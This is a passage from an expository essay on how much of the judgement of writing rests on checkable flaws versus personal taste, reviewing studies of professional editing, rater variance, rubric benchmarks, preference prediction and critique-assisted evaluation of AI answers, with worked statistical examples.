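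Complaints about emphasis divide in the same way. A critic may object that the council summary opens with the date of the meeting instead of the vote. Some news desks require the outcome in the first sentence, and there the objection can be checked against the rule. Without such a rule, most readers would probably still want the outcome early. Whether the cost or the repairs should come next depends on the intended reader, as judgments about missing content do.

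### What professional editors change

The editing study gives the most detailed picture of what skilled readers notice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, with instructions to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eight writers trained in creative writing then edited 200 of the paragraphs and labelled each problem in their own words, which produced about 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories, keeping only categories that at least four of the writers had raised.

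Eighteen writers, three from the first group, used the seven categories to edit all the paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits and chose "other" for only ten. Awkward wording accounted for 28 per cent of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20 per cent, unnecessary exposition for 18 per cent and clichés for 17 per cent. The remaining categories were purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tenses. Only tense consistency is mainly a matter of convention, so most of the edits did not correct errors that a grammar book could confirm. The shares were similar for all three models, though newer models may differ.

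Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same 50 paragraphs to three of the writers to find out how far editors agree. The three averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. The overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57, where 1 means they marked the same words. The researchers called this moderate agreement, but the measure doesn't correct for chance. If each writer had marked a random half of every paragraph, the overlap would have been about 0.5.

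The writers agreed more about where a problem was than about what it was. All three marked a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two labelled it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition. One deleted it, one shortened it to say that the numbers stared back, and one replaced it with an image of the numbers racing upwards. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought both labels were correct, since an overused phrase often tells readers something they could have inferred. An evaluator who judged only the claim "this is a cliché" might reject the critique even though three professionals had found fault with the passage.

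A critic can check part of a complaint about cliché by counting. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 per cent of the models' paragraphs, and phrases such as "sense of" and "weight of" were common there but rare or absent in the published human writing the researchers used for comparison. These counts are evidence that the phrases are overused, but they don't prove that a phrase spoils a particular paragraph. The writers edited one common pattern, which includes phrases like "a mix of fear and", 54 per cent of the time and left the other examples alone.

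### Separating shared taste, personal taste and noise

Asking the same readers to judge again can help separate differences in taste from noise, as with the disputed peer reviews. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, a study of how people judge facial attractiveness, set out a way to measure each. He defined shared taste as the standards that lead two judges, on average, to agree to some extent, and private taste as the standards of one judge that produce *replicable* disagreement with shared taste.

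For writing, the method treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + text + reader + reader-by-text + leftover

The text term is how far readers in general rate the text above or below average. The reader term is how generous the reader is. The reader-by-text term is how much more or less this reader likes this text than the first two terms predict. The leftover is whatever changes when the same reader rates the same text again. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings.

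Suppose four people rate three openings for the council summary from 1 to 10, and rate them again a week later.

| Reader | Opening A | Opening B | Opening C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5, 7 | 7, 7 | 3, 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 8, 8 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 9, 9 | 8, 6 | 4, 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 6, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **7** | **5** | **3** | **5** |

Ann and Ben disagree about opening B. Given the averages, each of them should have rated it about 5, but Ann gave it 7 both times while Ben gave it 2 and then 4. Dev gives lower ratings than Cara throughout, though both rank the openings in the same order.

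The calculation measures the spread due to each term with a mean square, which is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of those differences that are free to vary. For the openings, the averages of 7, 5 and 3 differ from the overall average of 5 by 2, 0 and −2. The squares add up to 8, and each average comes from eight ratings, so the sum of squares is 8 × 8 = 64. Two of the three averages are free to vary once the overall average is fixed, so the mean square is 64 / 2 = 32. The other terms work the same way.

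| Term | Mean square | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 64/2 = 32 | (32 − 4)/8 = 3.5 |
| Reader | 48/3 = 16 | (16 − 4)/6 = 2 |
| Reader-by-text | 24/6 = 4 | (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 |
| Leftover | 12/12 = 1 | 1 |

The subtractions in the last column remove the spread caused by other terms. For example, the openings' averages would differ a little because of noise and private taste even if all the openings were equally good.

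Hönekopp's index of private taste, adapted to texts, is

private share = V(reader-by-text) / [V(reader-by-text) + V(text)]

Private taste accounts for 1.5/(1.5 + 3.5), or 30 per cent, of the stable differences here. This assumes that Dev's low ratings come from using the scale more strictly. If Dev really likes all three openings less than the others do, the reader variance also belongs to private taste, and the share rises to (1.5 + 2)/(1.5 + 2 + 3.5), or 50 per cent. Hönekopp reported both versions. In one of his experiments, judges who gave lower ratings also tended to look at the faces for less time, which suggests that their low ratings partly reflected real dislike.

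If each reader had rated each opening only once, the reader-by-text variance could not have been separated from the leftover variance. The two add up to 2.5, and counting both as private taste would have made the private share look like 0.42 instead of 0.30. Repeat ratings from the same reader help average out the leftover variance but don't change that reader's taste. Adding more readers gives a better estimate of what readers like on average, but it doesn't change Ben's dislike of opening B.

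### When the texts are almost equally good

In Hönekopp's experiments, private and shared taste were about equally strong. In the first, 31 people rated 77 faces twice, a week apart, and the private share was 0.49. We can't infer much about writing from this figure, since it comes from ratings of faces, but another of his results should apply to any kind of rating. He compared faces whose average ratings were in the middle half with those in the top and bottom quarters. The private share averaged 0.84 for the similar faces and 0.35 for the varied ones. The variance due to private taste was nearly the same in both sets, at 0.64 and 0.68. The variance due to shared taste was 0.13 for the similar faces and 1.26 for the varied ones, because there were fewer differences between the similar faces for people to agree about.

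Experts' preferences between two pieces of writing appear to be harder to predict when the pieces are close in quality. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a model to score writing quality on an enlarged set of professional edits, treating each edited paragraph as better than its original. Nine professional writers then ranked drafts and revisions without seeing the scores. When the scores of two versions differed by half a point or less on a scale of 1 to 10, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When the scores differed by more than three points, they did so 80 per cent of the time.

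The scoring model may be poor at detecting small differences, so the 55 per cent doesn't prove that close calls are matters of taste. Still, a panel that agrees about very good and very bad texts may disagree about most pairs that a capable model produces. Training often compares several attempts by the same model at one request. As those attempts get closer in quality, a growing share of the differences between readers' verdicts is likely to come from personal taste and noise, even though the readers' tastes haven't changed.

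The scoring model agreed with 74 per cent of 4,729 existing judgements, but its agreement also depended on the kinds of text being compared. It almost always agreed when the choice was between a human text and an AI imitation, where the judgements favoured the human text. It agreed with 67 per cent of experts' choices between two human-written excerpts, and with 51 per cent of choices by members of the public between AI answers. An off-the-shelf AI-text detector, which does not measure quality, scored 65 per cent overall because it too did well on the comparisons between human and AI writing. A program can therefore agree with experts often because it recognises AI prose, without being able to tell good prose from bad.

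### Essay graders from six professions

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study by the Educational Testing Service in the United States, is the classic demonstration that readers weigh different qualities. The researchers gave 300 essays by first-year college students to 53 English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. These readers graded on a nine-point scale without shared instructions, because the researchers wanted to see how their judgments would differ without them.

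When Diederich and colleagues had 53 readers grade a set of essays, every essay received at least five different grades, and 94 per cent received at least seven. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because with so many readers a few eccentric grades are enough to fill the scale. The correlation between two readers' grades is a better guide, and its median was low, at 0.31. They attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or readers' idiosyncratic preferences, but didn't separate the two, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement would recur if the same readers graded the essays again.

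They also found substantial agreement, and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences. They identified the schools with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. A reader who cares most about mechanics will mark down an essay full of spelling mistakes that a reader who cares about ideas may admire. Both might accept every critique of the spelling and still give different grades.

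The number of schools should be treated with some caution. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier study with 20 readers and 38 essays, found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, which it said might be due to chance. Scholars of writing assessment have since criticised the 1961 study for reducing readers' judgements to a few factors. Haswell, who had been one of those critics, points out that Diederich meant the scale he later built from those factors to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, not to assign each paper a single score.

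Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. If k readers' grades correlate with one another at r on average, the average grades from two such panels should correlate at about kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. In Hönekopp's example of 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, the formula gives 0.90. For 53 readers and a correlation of 0.31, it gives about 0.96. A training reward based on a large panel's average could therefore be almost perfectly repeatable even if any two members often disagreed.

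### Expert and general readers of AI prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the preferences of 28 readers trained on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing with those of 516 college-educated members of the public. MFA-trained writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, unlabelled, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on an author's complete works before it wrote.

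The table gives the results for writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpts, and one below 1 means they favoured the human ones. Kappa measures agreement between readers beyond chance.

| Readers | AI excerpts from | Odds ratio | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Ordinary models | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| General | Ordinary models | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 0.67 |
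| General | Fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 0.12 |

The MFA readers strongly preferred human writing to that of ordinary models, while the general readers leaned towards the AI writing. After the models were fine-tuned, the MFA readers chose the AI excerpt about 58 per cent of the time and the general readers about 70 per cent.

The general readers' low kappa doesn't mean that they chose at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues argued that these readers' steady lean towards AI excerpts was a pattern and not noise. If every reader chose the AI excerpt 57 per cent of the time regardless of the pair, the group would have a clear preference, but any two readers would agree only about as often as chance predicts. Kappa can't show whether the rest of the disagreement came from private taste or carelessness, because telling them apart would again require repeated ratings.

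The experts' preference for human writing could have come from recognising which excerpts were AI-written. They weren't told, but the prose of ordinary models has recognisable habits, and the experts tended to like excerpts less when a detection program scored them as more likely to be AI. Features of style, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16 per cent of that link. But the experts agreed more about quality after the models were fine-tuned, when the program flagged only 3 per cent of the AI excerpts. If they had agreed only because they recognised AI writing, their agreement should have fallen.

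*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also compares experts with general readers, but decides results by majority vote. It found no significant difference between the two groups after fine-tuning, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin. Counting majority votes leaves far fewer data points, which makes a difference harder to detect, and it discards how divided each panel was. In both studies, experts' preferences on writing quality changed more than general readers' did.

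### Why readers want different things

People disagree about ordinary chatbot answers as well as about fiction. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes of disagreement between annotators in 100 examples from each of two collections. Annotators disagreed about how long an answer should be, though in aggregate they tend to favour long ones. They also disagreed about its layout and whether it suited a reader with a particular background or goal. For some requests, the choice came down to personal taste. Other disagreements were about whether a model should have refused to answer, which has little to do with style.

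As with missing content, a more specific request would prevent many of these disputes. Readers could still disagree about whether a poem is beautiful, even if the request specified a word limit and format.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) proposes a simple model of how readers can examine the same text and rank it differently. It describes each text by measurable features and gives each reader a set of weights, so the value of text x to reader j is

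U_j(x) = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jd·x_d

where x_1 to x_d are the features and w_j1 to w_jd are how much the reader cares about each. Suppose a plain opening scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for vividness, and a colourful one scores 0.4 and 0.8. Ann gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and vividness 0.2, so the plain opening is worth 0.76 to her and the colourful one 0.48. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, which make the plain opening worth 0.41 and the colourful one 0.68. They agree about every feature of both openings and disagree about which is better.

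Ann and Ben could both confirm that the colourful opening takes forty words to reach the vote. The judgement "The opening is too slow" also depends on how much weight the critic gives to brevity, which can't be determined from the text. Real readers may not add features up so neatly, and vividness is much harder to measure than length.

### Skill or shared training

One explanation for the agreement among trained readers is that taste is a skill. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose expert readers for their comparison because a good writer is also likely to be good at recognising quality in other people's work. On this view, which is close to Hume's, the general readers who liked the ordinary models' prose missed faults that were there. Experts agreed with one another more after the models were fine-tuned, which supports this view because something other than obvious AI habits must have guided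 them. A 1961 finding also supports it: readers in each profession agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If the English teachers' judgements had reflected only the habits of their profession, lawyers should have agreed better with other lawyers.

However, English teachers' grades may correlate better with everyone else's simply because these teachers grade essays for a living, so their grades contain less random error. Their standards may also be closest to the ones lawyers and executives learned at school.

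The other explanation is that the experts agree because similar teachers taught them the same things. The writer who disliked "seemed to" gave his teachers as a reason. The readers in the 2025 comparison came from leading American writing programmes, and many of the categories in the editing study are familiar classroom advice, such as "show, don't tell". Readers from another tradition might agree just as closely on different standards. A model trained on the experts' verdicts would then learn one tradition's preferences as if they were measures of quality. The researchers made a similar choice in one version of the scoring model, which they called a design decision: they gave every added paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10 and every one by an MFA student in a literary magazine 7.5.

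An experiment could help show whether professionals object to phrases like "hung in the air" because of experience or training. General readers would read a hundred AI-written stories, without any teaching about style, and then judge new ones. If they began to object to the phrases that professionals cut, experience alone would have taught them to notice something real about the prose. If only readers who had taken a writing course objected, the course would be the better explanation. Comparing MFA-trained readers with equally experienced editors of romance novels or newspapers would test whether people outside literary fiction share the same standards.

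A cliché is probably partly an objective flaw and partly a matter of taste. Skilled readers have seen "hung in the air" many times, and frequency counts can show that they are right to call it overused. Someone reading the phrase for the first time may find it striking, and has no reason to change their mind because of the counts.

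## How much of the judgement of writing can be checked

Researchers can estimate how much of the judgement of writing is checkable in two ways. They can collect the critiques or criteria that people use and count the share that are checkable, or they can test how well checks alone predict which texts people will prefer. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose an editor chooses among twenty summaries of the council minutes using ten criteria. Eight are checkable, such as whether the summary reports the vote correctly, and two concern how well it reads. Counting gives 80 per cent. But if all twenty summaries pass the eight checks, the checks can't help predict which one the editor will pick, so the second method gives zero.

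### Counting criteria by kind

Judgements are easier to count in rubrics than in critiques, because a rubric already splits them into separate items. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models tutor school students in science and mathematics. Subject experts wrote 15,220 criteria for 1,490 conversations, and the researchers tagged each criterion as objective (such as the correctness of a step) or subjective (such as tone and empathy).

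The share of criteria tagged as objective depends on how the researchers built the test. Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50 per cent, so the criteria probably overrepresent whatever those models found hard. They also gave critical criteria a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1. If a rubric has four objective criteria of weight 1 and one subjective criterion of weight 5, the objective ones make up 80 per cent of the criteria but 44 per cent of the marks. People can also disagree about the tags. The experts who labelled peer reviewers' complaints for *CLAIMCHECK* barely agreed on which were subjective.

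Other rubric writers exclude subjective criteria from the start. *PRBench* (2025), a test of financial and legal reasoning, admits a criterion only if it is true or false and most readers should agree on whether a response meets it, so almost none of its criteria should be subjective. A second group of experts accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid, which shows that professionals can write many objective criteria, but not that the excluded qualities are unimportant. The annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) write yes-or-no items before they see any response, using only the request. They can include implied requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people, but not qualities that readers recognise only when they read them, such as a surprising image.

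Rewording can also turn a subjective criterion into an objective one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" as an example of a subjective criterion. Under the guide's rules, a criterion like this is no longer subjective once the rubric explains its terms, for instance by counting a text as clear if it defines its main term and gives one example. An evaluator can check that in seconds, but a summary could meet both conditions and still be hard to follow. The new criterion tests for something that often accompanies clarity, but a count of objective criteria would still include it.

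More specific criteria seem to make judges agree more. *LH-Bench* (2026) compares two rubrics for models that turn a visual design into working code. With the first, judges gave general ratings of matters such as planning. With the second, they checked the record for specific events, such as whether the model created a particular file before it began the main work. Agreement (kappa) was 0.15 higher with the second rubric. However, experts wrote the second rubric and a model wrote the first, and the second had four items instead of eight, so the wording may not explain the whole gain.

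Studies of graders have had similar results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models graded research plans and agreed most on the more objective guidelines, such as whether a plan handled everything the task required. Kappa for these guidelines was about 0.57 to 0.63. *Autorubric* (2026) compares a model's grading with a person's on four questions. Kappa was 0.83 for a question that asked students to find the errors in a flawed answer, and 0.44 for the question with the lowest agreement. One criterion in that question, which gave credit for a partial explanation, had a kappa of −0.39 because the model kept giving credit where the person had not.

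Consistent grading doesn't prove that a rubric measures the quality of writing. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models graded other models' answers, and 73 per cent of repeated gradings were identical. Yet the essay scores never separated the six models that wrote the essays, however much guidance the graders received. The study can't show whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell good prose from bad, because no human marker read the essays.

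### Predicting what people choose

A count of criteria leaves out every quality that nobody wrote down. People's choices between texts can reflect those qualities too, so Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the choices themselves in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their preprint covers 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from seven fields: code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals for votes and other engagement.

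The researchers asked nobody to compare texts. They used what had already happened, and turned it into 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a story on a Reddit writing forum was heavily upvoted or whether a conference accepted a paper. They describe each preference as a sum:

preference = V + A + T + ε

V is the part that programs can measure, and A is the additional part that someone can articulate well enough for a judge to apply. T is the part that people share but the written criteria miss, and ε is noise and personal preference.

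To estimate these parts, the researchers built three models for each task. The program model uses only measurements made by programs, such as how a story divides into paragraphs. The written-criteria model also uses scores for criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud". A language model gives each text 1 if it clearly meets the criterion, 0.5 if it is borderline and 0 if it fails. The full model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they trained on the texts and their outcomes. They trained one version with only the text as input and another with the text and the scores, and used whichever did better.

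Most of the criteria came from automatic searches. In one method, a language model read texts with their outcomes and proposed criteria that might explain why the outcomes differed. It then read the texts those criteria had misclassified and proposed more.

The researchers measured each model's success with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen text that people preferred above a randomly chosen text that they didn't. If two popular stories score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unpopular ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the popular story scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

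The articulated share is the part of the full model's success that the written-criteria model matches:

articulated share = (AUC of written-criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvoted stories, the full model scored 0.792, which is 0.292 above 0.5. The written-criteria model scored 0.665, which is 0.165 above 0.5, or about 57 per cent of the full model's margin. The program model scored 0.609, which is 0.109 above 0.5, or 37 per cent of that margin.

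The table gives the results for fiction and peer review. The shares follow from the AUCs by the same formula.

| What the models predict | Programs | Written criteria | Full model | Program share | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers upvote a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 37% | 57% |
| Readers follow an online serial | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 55% | 66% |
| A publisher accepts a novel | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 38% | 84% |
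| Moderators remove a post | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 13% | 27% |
| A conference accepts a paper | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.777 | 36% | 61% |
| A conference highlights a paper | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 22% | 64% |
| Other researchers cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 50% | 58% |

These are shares of what the full model could predict, and it misranked about one in five pairs of stories. For papers, Spangher and colleagues could estimate how much the model missed, because several reviewers score each submission. The average recommendation from a random half of the reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. The comparison is biased in the reviewers' favour because their recommendations help determine the decision, but it suggests that the text contains signs of quality that the full model didn't learn.

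The figure for moderators is low for a different reason: that task combines four Reddit communities, including one for horror stories and one for discussing books, and each has its own rules. When the researchers fitted the models to the books community alone, the written-criteria model's AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.837. The moderators' reasons could mostly be put into words, but no single list of criteria covered all four communities.

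### What the programs measure

Spangher and colleagues audited the 940 measurements behind their program models and found only 17 that confirm a stated property of a text, such as that a piece of code passes its tests. All 17 belonged to one coding task. Another 918 were surface statistics such as length, structure and reading difficulty, and the other five were metadata or scores from other models. One measurement for fiction estimates the shape of a plot from the paragraphing and from how the density of verbs rises, which a critic couldn't use to prove that a plot is flat. The program share therefore doesn't measure how much judgement rests on objective flaws, and the 37 per cent for stories shows how far popularity follows surface features.

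The researchers then built proper checks wherever they could, but few texts contained anything to check. The fiction check applied to 0.4 per cent of stories and had an AUC of 0.49. For papers, checks of features such as statistics, tables and links had an AUC of 0.508. The researchers could compare revenue and profit with companies' official filings for 0.6 per cent of press releases, and the comparison didn't help to predict which releases news outlets picked up.

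Even in mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept. The checks had an AUC of at most 0.55, while the written criteria reached about 0.65. Askers presumably want correct answers, but if nearly all the answers to a question are correct, correctness can't explain why one of them was accepted, just as the eight checks couldn't explain the editor's choice of summary. Spangher and colleagues make the same point about published news, which editors have already checked.

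Some of the written criteria don't name checkable faults either. For upvoted jokes, the strongest criterion was "virality/shareability", with an AUC of 0.613 by itself. A language model that applies it is estimating how popular a joke will be, and an evaluator could check a critic's complaint that a joke won't spread only by waiting to see whether it does. The articulated share is better read as the part of people's choices that follows from reasons somebody can state, whether or not anyone can check those reasons.

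Citations and upvotes are not verdicts on a text's faults. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and readers may upvote a story they enjoyed despite a dead character reappearing in it. Even if a model predicted every upvote, we would still not know how many of the readers' complaints could be checked.

### Differences between fields and judges

Written criteria captured 85 per cent or more of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures are for the median task in each field. The share varied between tasks within a field, ranging from 74 to 92 per cent in mathematics.

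The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but written criteria captured 85 per cent of predictable preference in its middle task. Programs captured only 30 per cent. Besides shareability, one of the strongest criteria for jokes was misdirection, in which the teller sets up one reading and then reveals another. A language model can judge whether a joke does this, but a program that counts words can't.

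The articulated share also depended on who was judging. It was highest when experts picked a few winners from a large pool, lower when a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each text, and lowest when a community voted. For research papers, it was 64 per cent for conference highlights, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. The contrast was greater in fiction, where the written criteria did slightly better than the full model, at 0.605 against 0.593, for a magazine's annual list of fifty stories.

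Spangher and colleagues suggest that curators rely on reasons they can state because they have to defend their choices. They found a correlation of 0.46 between the number of people behind a judgement and the share that the criteria missed. They connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which members of a group learn by taking part and which changes too often to be written down. The correlation is weak evidence for that idea, because the number of judges mostly reflects whether the task involves an editor, a committee or a crowd. The experts' choices were the hardest to predict. For conference highlights, 64 per cent is a large share of a small amount, because the full model reached only 0.639.

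For critiques, it may matter more whether people judge a text for its own sake, as they do a story, paper or joke, or as a response to somebody else's question or proposal. In an appendix, Spangher and colleagues report that the criteria missed an average of 30 per cent of predictable preference for works judged for their own sake and 13 per cent for responses. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. But it fits the evidence that a specific request settles disputes about what a text should contain, because readers can judge an answer against its question and they usually have no such standard for a story.

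### Whether better criteria would close the gap

The written-criteria model might have done worse than the full model simply because the researchers hadn't found enough criteria. For upvoted stories, its AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the curve appeared to level off at 0.668. To estimate the value of criteria they hadn't found, they adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The main part of the formula is

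value of unfound criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the gain in AUC from the latest round of searching and μ is the proportion of that round's proposals that nobody had made before. If a round adds 0.006 and a quarter of its proposals are new, further searching should add no more than 0.002.

The bound holds only if the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first, although the researchers add an allowance for exceptions. It isn't always small. For conference highlights it is 0.086, enough to lift the written criteria from 0.589 past the full model's 0.639, so more searching could close the gap in that task.

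Poor wording and weak judges might also explain the gaps. Spangher and colleagues revised the instructions for each criterion until the scores stopped improving. They estimated that perfect wording would add at most 0.05 to the AUC and that a perfect judge would change it by at most 0.031. Neither change could close the gap of 0.127 for upvoted stories, but several gaps in mathematics and code are smaller than 0.05. Combining the criteria in more elaborate ways didn't help either.

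The criteria came from an existing collection of 53,413 or from language models, and nobody with experience of a field wrote any for this study. A fiction editor might be able to state something that both sources missed, so the shares are limits on what automatic searches can put into words. However, the full model's AUC for stories was still rising by about 0.03 with each doubling of the training data, so a larger training set would probably have lowered the articulated share.

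The full model may also have learned things that have nothing to do with quality. For upvoted stories, the researchers listed 70 such features, including the number of dialogue marks and the density of short paragraphs. Removing everything that a linear formula could predict from those features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The written criteria's share would rise from 57 to 70 per cent if measured against the lower figure.

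Spangher and colleagues applied this correction to 13 tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the uncorrected written-criteria model in only three, including upvoted stories and citations. For conference acceptance, the correction lowered the full model's score from 0.777 to 0.654, below the written-criteria model's 0.668. The correction is severe because it also removes real quality that happens to go with a listed feature, such as length, so the researchers treat the other ten results as uninformative. Even so, the evidence for a gap between the two models is much stronger for upvotes and citations than for acceptance.

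### What the written criteria miss

To find out what the criteria had missed, two people read 50 texts from each task that the full model rated highly and the written-criteria model rated poorly. In 62 per cent of the texts they saw a quality in the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist near the end. In 22 per cent they saw a quality that depended on comparison with other texts, usually novelty. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them. Novelty, like cliché, is hard to judge from one text because the reader has to know what other writers have done.

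These omissions affect which text a model picks. In 16 tasks, people had chosen among several texts written for the same occasion, such as stories responding to one prompt. The full model's pick matched people's choice more often than the written-criteria model's did in 13 of the 16 tasks. The difference was 6 percentage points for stories, judged by upvotes, and 17 for papers, judged by citations. When the two models picked different papers, the full model's pick was the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the written-criteria model's.

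Spangher and colleagues also tested selection on model-written text, as happens in training. For each prompt, three language models produced 18 candidates under six sets of instructions, and the researchers added the human responses. The written-criteria model and the full model ranked the same candidates. The full model's top candidate was at about the 70th percentile of the written-criteria ranking, while the written-criteria model's top candidate was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. The researchers conclude that selecting by written criteria loses unstated preferences, and they compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

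The result is suggestive, but no person judged the generated texts, so both rankings could be wrong. The full model can also use much of what the criteria measure, which alone would produce some of the difference. The researchers didn't train a writer on either model's scores, so it isn't known how far such a writer's stories would drift.

One of their examples suggests that unstated preferences don't fully explain the disagreement between the models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the written-criteria model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The scene had perfect scores for escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria for voice. The full model chose a first-person account without dialogue that had the opposite scores. Voice was already among the written criteria, so the disagreement was at least partly about how much weight to give it.

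## What happens when evaluators receive both kinds of critique

Spangher and colleagues studied choices that people made without seeing a critique. In critique-based oversight, the evaluator reads the critiques first, and they may change the verdict. A 2022 OpenAI experiment measured that change. Its evaluators received complaints about false statements, missing details and awkward phrasing in one list that did not separate objective flaws from matters of taste.

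### Summaries judged with and without help

Saunders and colleagues gave paid evaluators a passage, a question about it and an answer of up to a paragraph, and asked them to write as many different critiques of the answer as they could. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, longer than those the model had trained on. The researchers chose long passages so that help could make more of a difference.

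Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be severe but hard to spot. Evaluators judged each answer either with or without help, which made six conditions. For each question, six different people covered these conditions, and none had seen the passage before.

The help consisted of eight critiques from the same model that wrote the model-written answers. A program removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and displayed the estimates. Evaluators could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect, and gave each critique a severity and one of four categories.

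| Category | What it covers | What could settle such a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The answer lacks relevant information from the passage | The passage shows that the information was available, but only the question can show that it belonged in the answer |
| Accuracy | The answer gives incorrect information | The passage |
| Coherence | The answer is badly written, confusing or nonsensical | Sometimes the answer itself, like the unexplained "he" in the coronavirus sample, and otherwise the reader's judgement |
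| Other | Anything else | It depends on the complaint |

With help, evaluators found about 50 per cent more critiques. They criticised 78 per cent of the model's answers and gave an average rating of 4.9, compared with 54 per cent and 5.6 for evaluators without help. Those with help took most of their critiques from the list, edited only 15.3 per cent of the ones they took, and spent hardly any extra time.

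Critiques of every severity and category became more common. Minor critiques increased most among the severity levels, and coverage critiques increased most among the categories. Accuracy critiques increased only modestly. A coverage critique can be true without identifying a fault, so the 0.7-point drop in the average rating combines errors that evaluators would have missed with omissions they might not have minded. It isn't possible to tell from the rating how much each contributed.

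The result is clearer for the misleading answers, because their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Evaluators found it 45 per cent of the time with critiques and 27 per cent without (standard error 5 points for each). This is the best evidence in the experiment that critiques help people notice real flaws.

The people who wrote the misleading answers also judged the other critiques that evaluators made of those answers. They considered 73 per cent valid without help and 71 per cent valid with it, so help hardly changed the proportion. But evaluators wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones rose too. The average answer received 0.62 valid critiques without help and 0.96 with it. Dividing by the percentages gives totals of about 0.85 and 1.35, which leaves about 0.23 invalid critiques per answer without help and 0.39 with it. Another informed reader therefore rejected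 about a quarter of the critiques that evaluators wrote without help, even though the evaluators had the passage in front of them.

Saunders and colleagues also asked people which of two critiques was more helpful. The evaluators agreed with each other about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They agreed no more often than when they compared two answers. This is a difficulty for critique-based oversight, which relies on critiques being easier to judge than texts. However, choosing the more helpful critique requires judging importance as well as truth, so two people may agree that both critiques are true but disagree about which matters more.

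An earlier trial tested more directly whether critiques improve verdicts. The researchers asked people to compare answers, and used the combined verdict of five unaided evaluators as the standard. Critiques written by people brought a single evaluator significantly closer to that standard. Critiques written by models brought a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labelling. The main experiment therefore shows that help leads people to write more critiques and find more planted flaws, but not that it makes their ratings of ordinary answers more accurate.

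### Nitpicks and invented faults

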